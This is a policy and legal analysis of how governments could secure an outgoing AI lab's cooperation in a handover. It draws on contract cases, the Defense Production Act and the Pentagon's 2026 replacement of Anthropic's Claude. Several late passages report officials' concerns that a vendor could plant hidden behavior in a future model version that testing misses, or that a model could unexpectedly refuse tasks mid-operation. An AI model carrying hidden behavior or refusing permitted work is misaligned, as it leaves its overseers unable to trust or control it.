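A contractor usually states a refusal in a letter, but the evidence of stalling is spread across many polite emails. In the invented case, the rival might ask in the first week to meet the engineer who deals with failures in the training run. The lab replies a week later that she is on leave and offers a junior colleague, who can't answer half the questions. She returns in the fourth week but has only an hour to spare. By then, almost a third of the 90 days has passed, although the lab hasn't refused any request.

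To win damages, the project would have to prove that the lab could have done better and that this would have saved a specific amount of time or money. A court can make the lab produce internal messages, but normally long after the handover. The lab can also point to other causes, such as a successor that asked vague questions or a project office that took two weeks to approve access.

### AT&T and the Treasury's telephones

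A long dispute over the Treasury Department's telephone service shows how hard it can be to recover the cost of a delay with several causes. From 1988, the government divided its long-distance service between AT&T and Sprint under two ten-year contracts and periodically made them compete on price for a larger share. AT&T won the 1995 round, which set its target share at 76% of the revenue. To reach that target, GSA chose to move the Treasury from Sprint to AT&T.

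Sprint had a lot to lose. Its officials estimated that the Treasury accounted for about $100 million of the $219 million Sprint earned from the program that year, according to Route Fifty's *AT&T wins FTS rematch; feds to save $600m* (1995). Nextgov's *Treasury's move to AT&T sparks Sprint protest* (1996) reported that Sprint formally protested, arguing that flaws in GSA's decision would keep the government from achieving its expected savings of about $200 million a year.

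Sprint had supplied wiring inside the Treasury's buildings, all the way to the users' equipment, while AT&T's responsibility ended where the local line entered the building. The contracts didn't require the two companies' networks to work together except in national emergencies. The Treasury suspended the move in April and May 1997, and the work ran well past the six months AT&T thought it had been promised.

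AT&T, which had no contract with Sprint to sue on, sued GSA for breach of contract. In May 2001 GSA's board of contract appeals ruled that GSA hadn't breached the contract. Borwick (2001), in *AT&T Communications v. General Services Administration*, wrote that the contract didn't fix a six-month deadline, because the government could adjust the period as needed. GSA had failed to tell AT&T about some of the Treasury's conditions for moving, but AT&T hadn't shown that knowing them would have let it finish in six months. The board thought the difficulties were as much AT&T's fault as the government's.

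GSA also claimed $43.69 million from AT&T for the late transition. The board denied that claim too, because the government had probably caused some of the delay. GSA had meanwhile withheld as much as $30 million from AT&T based on the claim. It had to pay back whatever it still held, but without interest, so withholding can hurt a contractor even when the agency turns out to be wrong. The board's other awards were small for a program of this size. AT&T recovered about $5.5 million in charges and credits, and GSA recovered $1.8 million over a billing dispute.

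AT&T appealed, seeking restitution, as Prost noted in the appeal court's opinion. It lost in July 2002, according to a Department of Commerce case list. Washington Technology's *AT&T Wins 'Disappointing' Victory in GSA Claim* (2001) reported that an AT&T lawyer had complained that the board's decision "essentially eliminates" the government's duty to act in good faith. That seems overstated, since AT&T lost largely because its contract lacked the deadline it relied on and it couldn't show that GSA was the main cause of the delay.

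The successor and the government each bore most of their own costs from the delay. Sprint presumably kept earning money from the lines that hadn't moved. A rival lab taking over a training run would be in AT&T's position unless its own contract specified what the government owed it if the incumbent's help came late.

### When a court will order the work

Specific performance is a court order to do what was promised rather than pay damages. American and English courts treat it as an exception. They first ask whether money would be an adequate substitute, and for most services it is, because the customer can hire someone else and bill the original contractor.

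A half-trained frontier model is a better candidate than most for a court order compelling performance. Nobody else sells that model, and valuing months of lost progress would take a lot of guesswork. The government would have a decent argument that damages would be inadequate, particularly if hospitals or the armed forces depended on the deployed models.

The greater obstacle is supervision, because a judge must be able to tell whether an order has been obeyed. In Co-operative Insurance v Argyll (1997), a supermarket in Sheffield had promised in its lease to stay open during normal hours but closed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order it to reopen. Lord Hoffmann distinguished an order to carry on an activity, which might bring the parties back to court repeatedly, from an order to achieve a result, which a judge can inspect once. American courts are sometimes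 more willing to order performance. In Laclede Gas v. Amoco (1975), a federal appeals court directed an oil company to keep supplying propane to a utility under a long-term contract, noting the public interest in the supply.

Some parts of a handover fall on the easier side of Hoffmann's line. A judge could order a lab to copy the latest checkpoint to the project's computers by Friday, or to hand over the logs and passwords, and an expert could confirm that the lab had done so. An order to "cooperate" or use best efforts would be much harder to police, and teaching is the part of the handover most like those duties.

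An order issued after a full trial would come too late for a 90-day handover, so the government would need a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant within days or weeks. To get one, it would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored an injunction. Judges are also more cautious about preliminary injunctions that require a party to act than about those that tell it to stop.

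### Companies can be ordered, but employees can resign

Courts have long refused to make a person work. In Lumley v Wagner (1852), an English judge stopped the opera singer Johanna Wagner from performing at a rival London theatre but accepted that he couldn't make her sing at the one she had signed with. Courts refuse partly because a forced performance may be a bad one and partly because compelled labor resembles servitude.

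In the United States, this second reason has constitutional backing. The Thirteenth Amendment (1865) abolished slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and in Bailey v. Alabama (1911) the Supreme Court applied it to an ordinary employment contract. Alonzo Bailey had taken a $15 advance for a year's farm work and left after about a month. He was convicted of fraud under an Alabama law that treated leaving without repaying the money as evidence of the crime. The Court struck the law down because it used criminal punishment to keep people at work. A worker who breaks a contract may owe damages, but the state can't imprison him for leaving the job.

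The amendment protects people, not companies, so a court may order a company to perform even though it can do so only through its employees. Suppose a judge ordered the outgoing lab to keep 50 experienced engineers on the handover. The lab could comply by moving people from other projects or paying them to stay, but the engineers could still resign. The federal rule on injunctions binds employees who know of the order, so an engineer couldn't help the lab defy it by deleting logs, but the rule doesn't require anyone to stay in the job.

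If the lab lost too many people to comply with a court order, it would have a defence against contempt (the penalty for disobeying a court), provided it had made every reasonable effort to comply. A judge would presumably be suspicious if the key engineers resigned together and joined an affiliate of the lab a month later. An order that named particular engineers would come much closer to compelling personal service, but the successor may need such an order if only three people understand why the run keeps failing.

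### Which court could the US government use?

Federal district courts can hear lawsuits by the United States and issue injunctions, but the Contract Disputes Act sends the government's claims under an ordinary procurement contract to the contracting officer first. If the contractor contests the officer's decision, the dispute goes to a board or the Court of Federal Claims. In United States v. J & E Salvage (1995), a federal appeals court held that the government couldn't bypass this process by suing in district court to recover surplus goods it had sold by mistake.

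The boards and the Court of Federal Claims mainly award money in contract disputes, and the government itself has argued that a board can't order performance. When HMRTech2, a small company, asked the Armed Services Board to make the Air Force let it compete for orders under its contract, the Air Force objected that the board had no jurisdiction to grant specific performance, and the company withdrew the request. Scott recounts in *Appeal of HMRTECH2, LLC* that the board still heard the case because it raised a basic question about what the contract meant. A board could similarly rule that "phase-in training" includes a lab's private methods. The board couldn't make the lab provide that training, but an agency could use the ruling to press the lab.

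The government has a better chance in district court when the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply. The Act generally doesn't cover other transaction agreements, which are flexible agreements that agencies often use for prototypes, so the form of the original contract could determine whether a judge has the power to grant an injunction. The parties to a joint international project would have to follow the law and use the forum named in their contract.

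The nearest precedent for a federal court order is a 1975 dispute in which the Newport News shipyard stopped work on a nuclear-powered cruiser because it contested the Navy's option to buy the ship. A federal district court ordered the yard to keep working while the two sides negotiated, with the Navy covering its costs. The case shows that a judge will sometimes keep a major defense contractor at work, but it involved shipbuilding rather than services and began before Congress passed the Contract Disputes Act. There seems to be no reported case in which the United States has obtained an order making a service contractor train or assist its successor.

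### HP v. Oracle and Vertex v Powergen

Two private disputes suggest which parts of a handover a court might enforce. Oracle's database software ran on HP servers that used Itanium chips. In 2010 the companies settled a lawsuit over Oracle's hiring of HP's former chief executive, and Oracle agreed in the settlement to keep offering its products on HP's machines. In March 2011 Oracle announced that it would stop developing software for Itanium, and HP sued in California.

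In August 2012 the trial judge, James Kleinberg, ruled that Oracle had to keep adapting its products for HP's Itanium servers, at its own expense, for as long as HP sold the servers, and Oracle resumed the work. This is encouraging for a government in a similar position, because a court compelled a reluctant technology company to continue skilled engineering for a competitor.

But the facts were unusually favorable. Oracle had been doing this work for years, so anyone could compare its new releases with the old ones and with its releases for other machines. It could do most of the work in its own offices, without teaching HP how the software was written. Even so, the order came more than a year after HP sued and didn't repair the damage. In 2016 a jury awarded HP about $3 billion for lost profits, partly because the announcement had driven customers away. An appeals court upheld the award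 in 2021.

By contrast, the High Court in London refused an injunction in Vertex v Powergen (2006). Vertex ran customer services for Powergen, a British energy supplier, under a long outsourcing contract. When Powergen tried to end the contract early, Vertex asked the court to keep it in force until trial. The judge reasoned that the contract depended on close daily cooperation, many of its duties were too loosely defined to enforce by order, and Vertex could seek damages. The contract limited those damages, but the judge didn't think the limit made them inadequate, because Vertex had agreed to it. However, the Court of Appeal later held in AB v CD (2014) that a cap on damages can count in favor of an injunction.

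In Vertex, the contractor wanted to stay and the customer wanted it gone, which is the reverse of a handover, but the judge's worry about forcing two hostile companies to work together applies either way. Keeping the deployed models running for another three months looks more like HP v. Oracle, because the lab already runs them and the project can measure whether it continues. Teaching a rival's engineers looks more like Vertex. A sensible government lawyer would ask for continued operation and delivery of specific files, and perhaps leave the teaching to negotiation.

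### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the US government order work without relying on the contract. Under Title I, the President can require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services, and to put them ahead of other work, when necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have delegated this power to several departments. A company that receives such an order, called a rated order, must also give priority to the purchases it needs to fill the order, so the requirement passes down the supply chain.

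A company generally has to accept a rated order, but the Commerce Department's rules, which cover most industrial goods and services, let it reject an order for a service it doesn't perform or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. It may also reject an order from a private firm that makes the same item or performs the same service itself. In the invented case, the rival lab trains models itself, so it probably couldn't place the order for help, and the government would have to do so directly.

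Departments are still writing rules under the Act. In December 2026, the Interior Department issued procedures for energy orders, adapted from the Energy Department's, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). The procedures also require firms to accept rated orders, with some exceptions, and treat willful violations as crimes.

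The Act punishes a willful violation of Title I with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General sentencing law may permit larger fines, but the hypothetical lab, with $20 billion a year in private revenue, takes in $10,000 about every sixteen seconds. Its executives would worry much more about prison, though prosecutors would have to prove that they broke the rules on purpose. Stalling is harder to prosecute than refusal for the same reason it is harder to sue over.

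The power to seek an injunction is probably more useful. The government can ask a court to order compliance, and the Act says the court "shall" grant an order once the government shows a violation. The government would then be able to go to a district court without first going through the Contract Disputes Act. A judge might still refuse, since in Hecht v. Bowles (1944) the Supreme Court read nearly identical words in a wartime price-control law as leaving judges free to do so. Even so, the judge would be enforcing a national defense statute, which is a stronger starting point than a vague promise in a service contract.

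The Act also protects a company that complies. If the lab had to take engineers off a private customer's project to fill a rated order, the customer generally couldn't recover damages for the delay, so the lab would have one less good reason to refuse.

### Are these powers in force in December 2026?

On December 5, the government could still issue a rated order under the Defense Production Act, but it had only six days left to do so unless Congress extended the Act again. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically. It had extended the deadline from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending bill, moved the deadline to December 11. The President signed the stopgap act on September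 2, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. A 90-day handover that started on December 5 would run twelve weeks past the new deadline.

The power to issue priority orders expires unless Congress renews it, though a few sections of the Act are permanent, including the one that protects companies from liability for obeying. Congress usually renews the Act in time, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. A joint project that relied on the Act for its exit plan would risk a lapse during the handover.

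A pending House bill would extend the deadline to September 30, 2031, but it might also prevent the government from using priority orders for a handover. The bill would limit these orders to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A change of contractor would not qualify unless a President declared an emergency because of it. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

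### Would the Act reach a handover between AI labs?

No court has decided whether the Act covers AI training, let alone whether the government could use it to make one lab teach another. The question matters more in practice now that the Pentagon has threatened to use the Act against the frontier lab Anthropic.

The argument that it does begins with the Act's definitions. "Services" include any effort needed to develop, produce or use a critical technology item, or needed for other national defense programs. "Materials" include technical information and services ancillary to using a product. Training a model for a defense program fits the first definition fairly well, and showing a successor how to operate it arguably fits the second. An outgoing lab that has done this work for five years can hardly claim that it doesn't perform the service.

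Opponents can answer that the Act exists to get things made and delivered. Critics made a similar argument about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Act to require developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests. At a March 2024 House hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", they said the order turned a law for increasing production into one for regulating an industry. Supporters of the order could point to a section of the Act that lets the President collect information about industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court ruled on the question. This objection seems weaker against an order to keep running models that the government already uses, because such an order demands a service.

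A lab has a stronger case against being forced to disclose its technology to a competitor. The Act once let the government requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. A lab could argue that making it give its weights or private methods to a rival would amount to requisition. It could also argue that the rules let it reject an order that departs from its regular terms of sale, and that those terms forbid customers to use its technology to build competing models, as AI companies' terms commonly do. The Act's section on collecting information also keeps confidential business information secret by default, though the President can release it by finding that secrecy would harm the national defense.

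Constitutional objections would follow. The Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before it reads an old statute as giving the executive a new power of great economic or political importance, and a law from 1950 doesn't mention AI. A lab might also claim that compelled training is compelled speech. That argument is stronger if the government wants to change a model's behavior than if it wants a training run restarted with the same settings.

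The opponents' argument about scarcity is less convincing. The Congressional Research Service describes a condition under which the President must find that a material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute applies that condition to controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so an order to one lab to finish one job probably wouldn't need to meet it.

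A lab's engineers can still quit even if the Act compels the lab to perform. Title I expressly excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power, and the Act's separate power to settle labor disputes expired in 1953. A rated order, like an injunction, therefore binds the company but can't make the people with the necessary knowledge stay. Only the US government could issue the order, so the other members of a joint project would depend on its willingness to do so.

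The government probably came closest to this situation in March 2021, when it wanted more of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine and arranged for Merck, a competitor, to help make it. The White House used the Defense Production Act to help equip Merck's plants. Johnson & Johnson had to share its manufacturing know-how, but both companies had agreed to the partnership, so officials didn't have to test whether they could order the company to share it.

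## Are frontier labs bound today, and what did the Pentagon's removal of Claude show?

Frontier labs that sell to the US government probably owe it little help with a handover. Their main defense agreements fall outside the FAR, agencies often reach their models through other companies, and federal guidance on buying AI leaves the details to each contract. In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace a frontier lab at short notice after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Removing Claude from military systems took about seven months.

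### The agreements of July 2025

In July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic called its agreement a two-year prototype other transaction agreement, and the department had used the same term for OpenAI's a month earlier. Google and xAI presumably signed this kind of agreement too, since the same office made all four awards for similar work.

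The FAR's clauses don't apply automatically to other transaction agreements, so these labs owe no training or cooperation under the continuity-of-services clause unless they agreed to it. Officials may copy a FAR clause into such an agreement, or write a better one. But a prototype agreement is meant to test whether something works, and an official trying four rival models has little reason to plan for one lab to train another. The full agreements don't appear to be public, so they could contain some transition duty.

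The department could also add an exit plan later. If it held a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can generally give the same firm the follow-on production work without another competition. The lab would want that larger deal, so officials could ask for an exit plan in return. Because the Contract Disputes Act generally doesn't cover these agreements, the government might be able to ask a district court to enforce the plan.

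Civilian agencies had less to bargain with. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, so an agency buying under it can't put much pressure on Anthropic by withholding payment.

### Buying through another company

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One platform was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote the order in Anthropic's lawsuit over Claude's removal.

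In an arrangement like this, the agency has a contract with Palantir or a cloud company, which has its own contract with the lab. The lab may have no contract with the agency for that work. If the agency's contract contains the continuity-of-services clause, Palantir must provide the training and cooperation, but the lab has to do only what it promised Palantir. Palantir could teach a successor how Maven sends questions to Claude, but it couldn't explain how Anthropic trained the model.

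A lab's limits on how a customer uses its model can reach the customer through a chain of contracts without the lab taking on any duty to the customer. Anthropic's partners accepted a usage policy that restricted what the military could do with Claude, so in practice the military was bound by terms it had not itself negotiated for each platform.

Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports the Justice Department's position that the Pentagon's later ban on Anthropic covered only efforts in which Anthropic was a formal subcontractor. Under that reading, a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to. Similarly, if a joint AI project required its contractor to extend transition-out duties to all subcontractors, those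 duties might not reach a lab whose model the contractor had only licensed.

### The White House memo and GSA's draft clause

The White House's budget office addressed some of these risks in memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025. It told agencies to guard against dependence on a single AI vendor through contract terms on knowledge transfer and data and model portability. When a contract ends, agencies are to use whatever rights they negotiated to keep access to their data and to products derived from that data.

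These instructions bind agencies, so a lab is bound only by what an agency writes into its contract. The memo doesn't include a standard clause, a number of days or a test of whether the successor has learned anything. "Model portability" is ambiguous, because an agency might take it to mean delivery of the weights, while a lab might take it to mean only that the agency can move its customised version of the model from one cloud company to another.

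The memo would not have helped the Pentagon much in 2026. It applies mainly to solicitations issued from about October 2025, after the four defense awards, and it excludes AI used as part of a national security system, where a sudden loss of service could do the most harm.

GSA proposed an AI clause in March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The draft dealt mainly with the government's right to use a model for any lawful purpose and the ownership and protection of government data. Terms like these could help an agency take its data to another vendor, but they wouldn't help the new vendor continue the original vendor's training run. AI companies and other contractors objected to parts of the draft, so the wording may have changed since.

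### The dispute over use limits

By January 2026, Anthropic's partners had accepted a looser policy than the one for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

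In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to several AI models. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

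The Pentagon replied that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander could reasonably object to such a requirement, whatever one thinks of the two bans.

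Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier. He was already making this offer during the negotiations, before the threats began.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the restrictions.

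The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply chain designation implies that a supplier is too dangerous to use, while an order under the Act would have implied that Claude was essential. Lin later relied on this contradiction when she rejected the Pentagon's explanation for the designation.

Hegseth chose the designation, so no court had to decide whether the Act could make a lab provide its model on new terms. Even if he had chosen the Act, a joint AI project could have learned only a little about handovers from the case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's description of the meeting, he threatened to change the conditions on which the Pentagon used Claude, not to make Anthropic give its weights to a competitor or teach a competitor's engineers.

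### The six-month phase-out

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, but said Anthropic would work toward a smooth transition to another provider. The next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though he allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. He wrote that Anthropic had better "be helpful during this phase out period" or he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

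A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for no more than six months, "to allow for a seamless transition". He also ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

Six months is about twice the period of help available under the standard continuity clause. But the two posts left out almost everything else a transition clause needs. They didn't cite a contract clause or statute requiring Anthropic to stay, or specify what help it owed, who would receive it or what the government would pay. A lab that wanted to do the minimum could easily have argued that it was already being helpful.

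Part of Hegseth's order also worked against the phase-out. It immediately barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon got Claude mostly through such companies. Read literally, the order required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude while forbidding the companies that delivered it to deal with Anthropic. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

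Many civilian agencies didn't use the six months. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and GSA withdrew Anthropic's models from USAi, its shared AI platform. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems within a week. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". An agency can apparently stop using an AI model for general office work, or replace it with another, with very little preparation.

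Other agencies had more work to do to remove Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would ideally have done before the ban. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause projects that used Claude. These instructions suggest some agencies didn't know what would stop working.

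Hegseth did not sign the formal designation until March 3, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On March 5 the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1. The Pentagon was therefore still negotiating to keep Anthropic as a supplier during the first week of the phase-out.

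### How little the phase-out required of Anthropic

Anthropic's uncontested evidence showed that it can't "access, alter, or shut down" a copy of Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train and deliver a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude for months without much help from Anthropic. If the company had refused to cooperate, it could have withheld new versions, stopped answering technical questions or disputed the Pentagon's right to keep using the old ones. Any of these might have caused trouble, but none would have switched off a model in the middle of an operation. A lab that ran the model in its own data centers would have had far more power to obstruct the phase-out.

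Michael's memo, by contrast, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. The government later backed away from that claim in Lin's court and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. That risk is harder to dismiss, because testing can miss hidden behavior in a model. But it also applies to other labs' models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

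Anthropic's main contribution to continuity was a file it had already delivered, whereas an incumbent contractor's engineer who keeps a laboratory's accelerator running has to come to work every day. The phase-out of Claude is therefore better evidence of how quickly the Pentagon could move its users than of how well a lab cooperates.

It isn't clear that Anthropic was under orders to continue its services for most of the period. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the government from carrying out the President's and Hegseth's directives. One of those directives contained Hegseth's instruction that Anthropic must continue its services, so on its face the injunction covered that instruction. The injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other providers by lawful means. Anthropic still had its existing agreements and its commercial relationships with its partners, and the U.S.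 District Court for the Northern District of California describes no attempt by the company to withdraw Claude.

Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to help. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company expected the government's measures, if they took full effect, to cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because other businesses would avoid it. More than a hundred corporate customers asked it about the dispute, and they would have been much harder to reassure if Anthropic had cut off the military during a conflict.

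The government was still interested in Anthropic's models. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials discussed working with it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy the model. A lab that expects to sell its next model to the government has some reason to cooperate while the government removes an earlier one.

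### How long the replacement took

Some people who worked with the military's AI systems reportedly expected replacing Claude to take up to 18 months, partly because new software needs security approval before it can run on classified networks. The Pentagon moved considerably faster than that.

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael reportedly said that month that about two-thirds of the work had already moved. On September 10 he told reporters that about 90% had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

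The Pentagon said in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC reported the statement on October 5, according to a Korean news summary (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). October 5 was 220 days after the President's order and 39 days past the six months he had allowed. The Pentagon may have stopped using Claude somewhat earlier.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Michael didn't define them. They could count users or systems, for example, and neither would measure how much the remaining 10% mattered. Taken at face value, the figures show the pace slowing after June. The Pentagon moved two-thirds of the work in roughly the first three or four months, then less than a quarter over most of the summer. That would make sense if it left the difficult systems until last. But the final tenth took less than four weeks, so either those systems were less difficult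 than they looked or the deadline made people work faster.

Maven, the best-known of these systems, is a case in point. Michael said in September that all of the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago". 정 relays the BBC's finding that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took about two months longer because Claude was embedded in many systems, and names Maven as one of them. (October 5 is only about five weeks after the end of August, so "two months" seems to be a loose estimate.)

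Both accounts could be right, since Maven might have moved early while less prominent systems took longer. But Michael had an interest in describing the move as quick and painless, because he had written the memo that justified it and the department was still defending the decision in court. If some Maven users kept using Claude after he said the work had moved, the Pentagon's most important case took longer than he suggested. His statement is evidence that Maven moved quickly, but it is weaker evidence than an audit would be.

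His description of the replacements deserves similar caution. He told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he gave no test results. Another US official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build AI agents. The comparison therefore shows that a useful service depends on more than the model, not that the replacement models were worse.

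Much of the work of replacing Claude fell on other companies. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government, with no clear guidance on what the rules covered. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A government that counts only its own staff time would underestimate the work required for a quick change like this.

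The Pentagon was still much quicker than GSA, whose last telephone transition finished more than three years late. A language model is in some respects easier to replace than a telephone line. Several labs sell them, and an engineer can often send the same question to a different model. The instructions may need rewriting and someone has to check the results, but nobody has to install new cables. The Pentagon had also signed agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals before the dispute began, so it already had potential replacements.

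Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any lab can fall behind. That seems right, and following his advice costs less than most of what goes into an exit plan. Agencies that already use models from two labs can shift work between them without either lab's help.

### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and different courts heard the challenges. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power, and companies challenge its use in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

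Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, six months to the day after the President's order. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and hadn't given it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk under Section 3252. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had supplied it instead.

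Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not require it to keep Claude. She objected to the punishment, particularly the government-wide ban and the order forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the decision, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

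The Pentagon won the other case on September 25. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion found "ample support" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026) for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

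Katsas took seriously Hegseth's concern that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This concern is broader than the one about a remote off switch, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task without anyone at the lab intervening. The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. In April, the same three judges had similarly been reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and had declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on.

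Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticized the ruling, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

The rulings differ on the Pentagon's motives, but both can stand because they concern different laws and, in part, different government actions.

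| Government action | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| President's order that every agency stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out. |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down. |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Lin struck it down. |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The D.C. Circuit panel upheld it. |

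On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon wouldn't have to bring Claude back.

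The more basic problem for a government that needs an outgoing lab's help is that both laws let officials remove a lab they distrust, but neither makes the lab train anyone. Using one at the start of a handover would have the same drawback as debarring the incumbent, and would probably also start a lawsuit.

Under Lin's ruling, a lab doesn't lose its right to criticize the government in public by being a contractor. If it does so and officials then penalize it during a handover, it may claim that they are punishing its criticism instead of enforcing its contract. Officials would be in a much stronger position if the contract set out the lab's duties and the consequences of breaching them before any dispute began. The February posts specified neither the duties nor the consequences.

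### Replacing Claude was not a transfer

The Pentagon's removal of Claude was a substitution, in which models that OpenAI and xAI had trained independently took over work Claude had done. No reporting shows Anthropic handing over weights, a training run or staff to a rival. OpenAI's engineers didn't need to know why Anthropic had trained Claude as it did, because they weren't going to continue training it.

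A six-month phase-out can therefore be roughly long enough for a large government customer to change AI models, at least when several good ones are available and the outgoing lab doesn't obstruct the change. This is evidence that a joint project could do the same for its deployed services. In the invented case, the project might keep running the outgoing lab's models on its own computers while it tested the rival's, then move its users to the rival's models over a few months. This would be harder if the outgoing lab's model were much better than any alternative.

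If the project had already spent $300 million on computing for the half-trained model, replacing it as the Pentagon replaced Claude would waste most of that money. The Pentagon needed no checkpoints, training code or teaching from Anthropic, so its experience doesn't show whether a lab would provide them under pressure.

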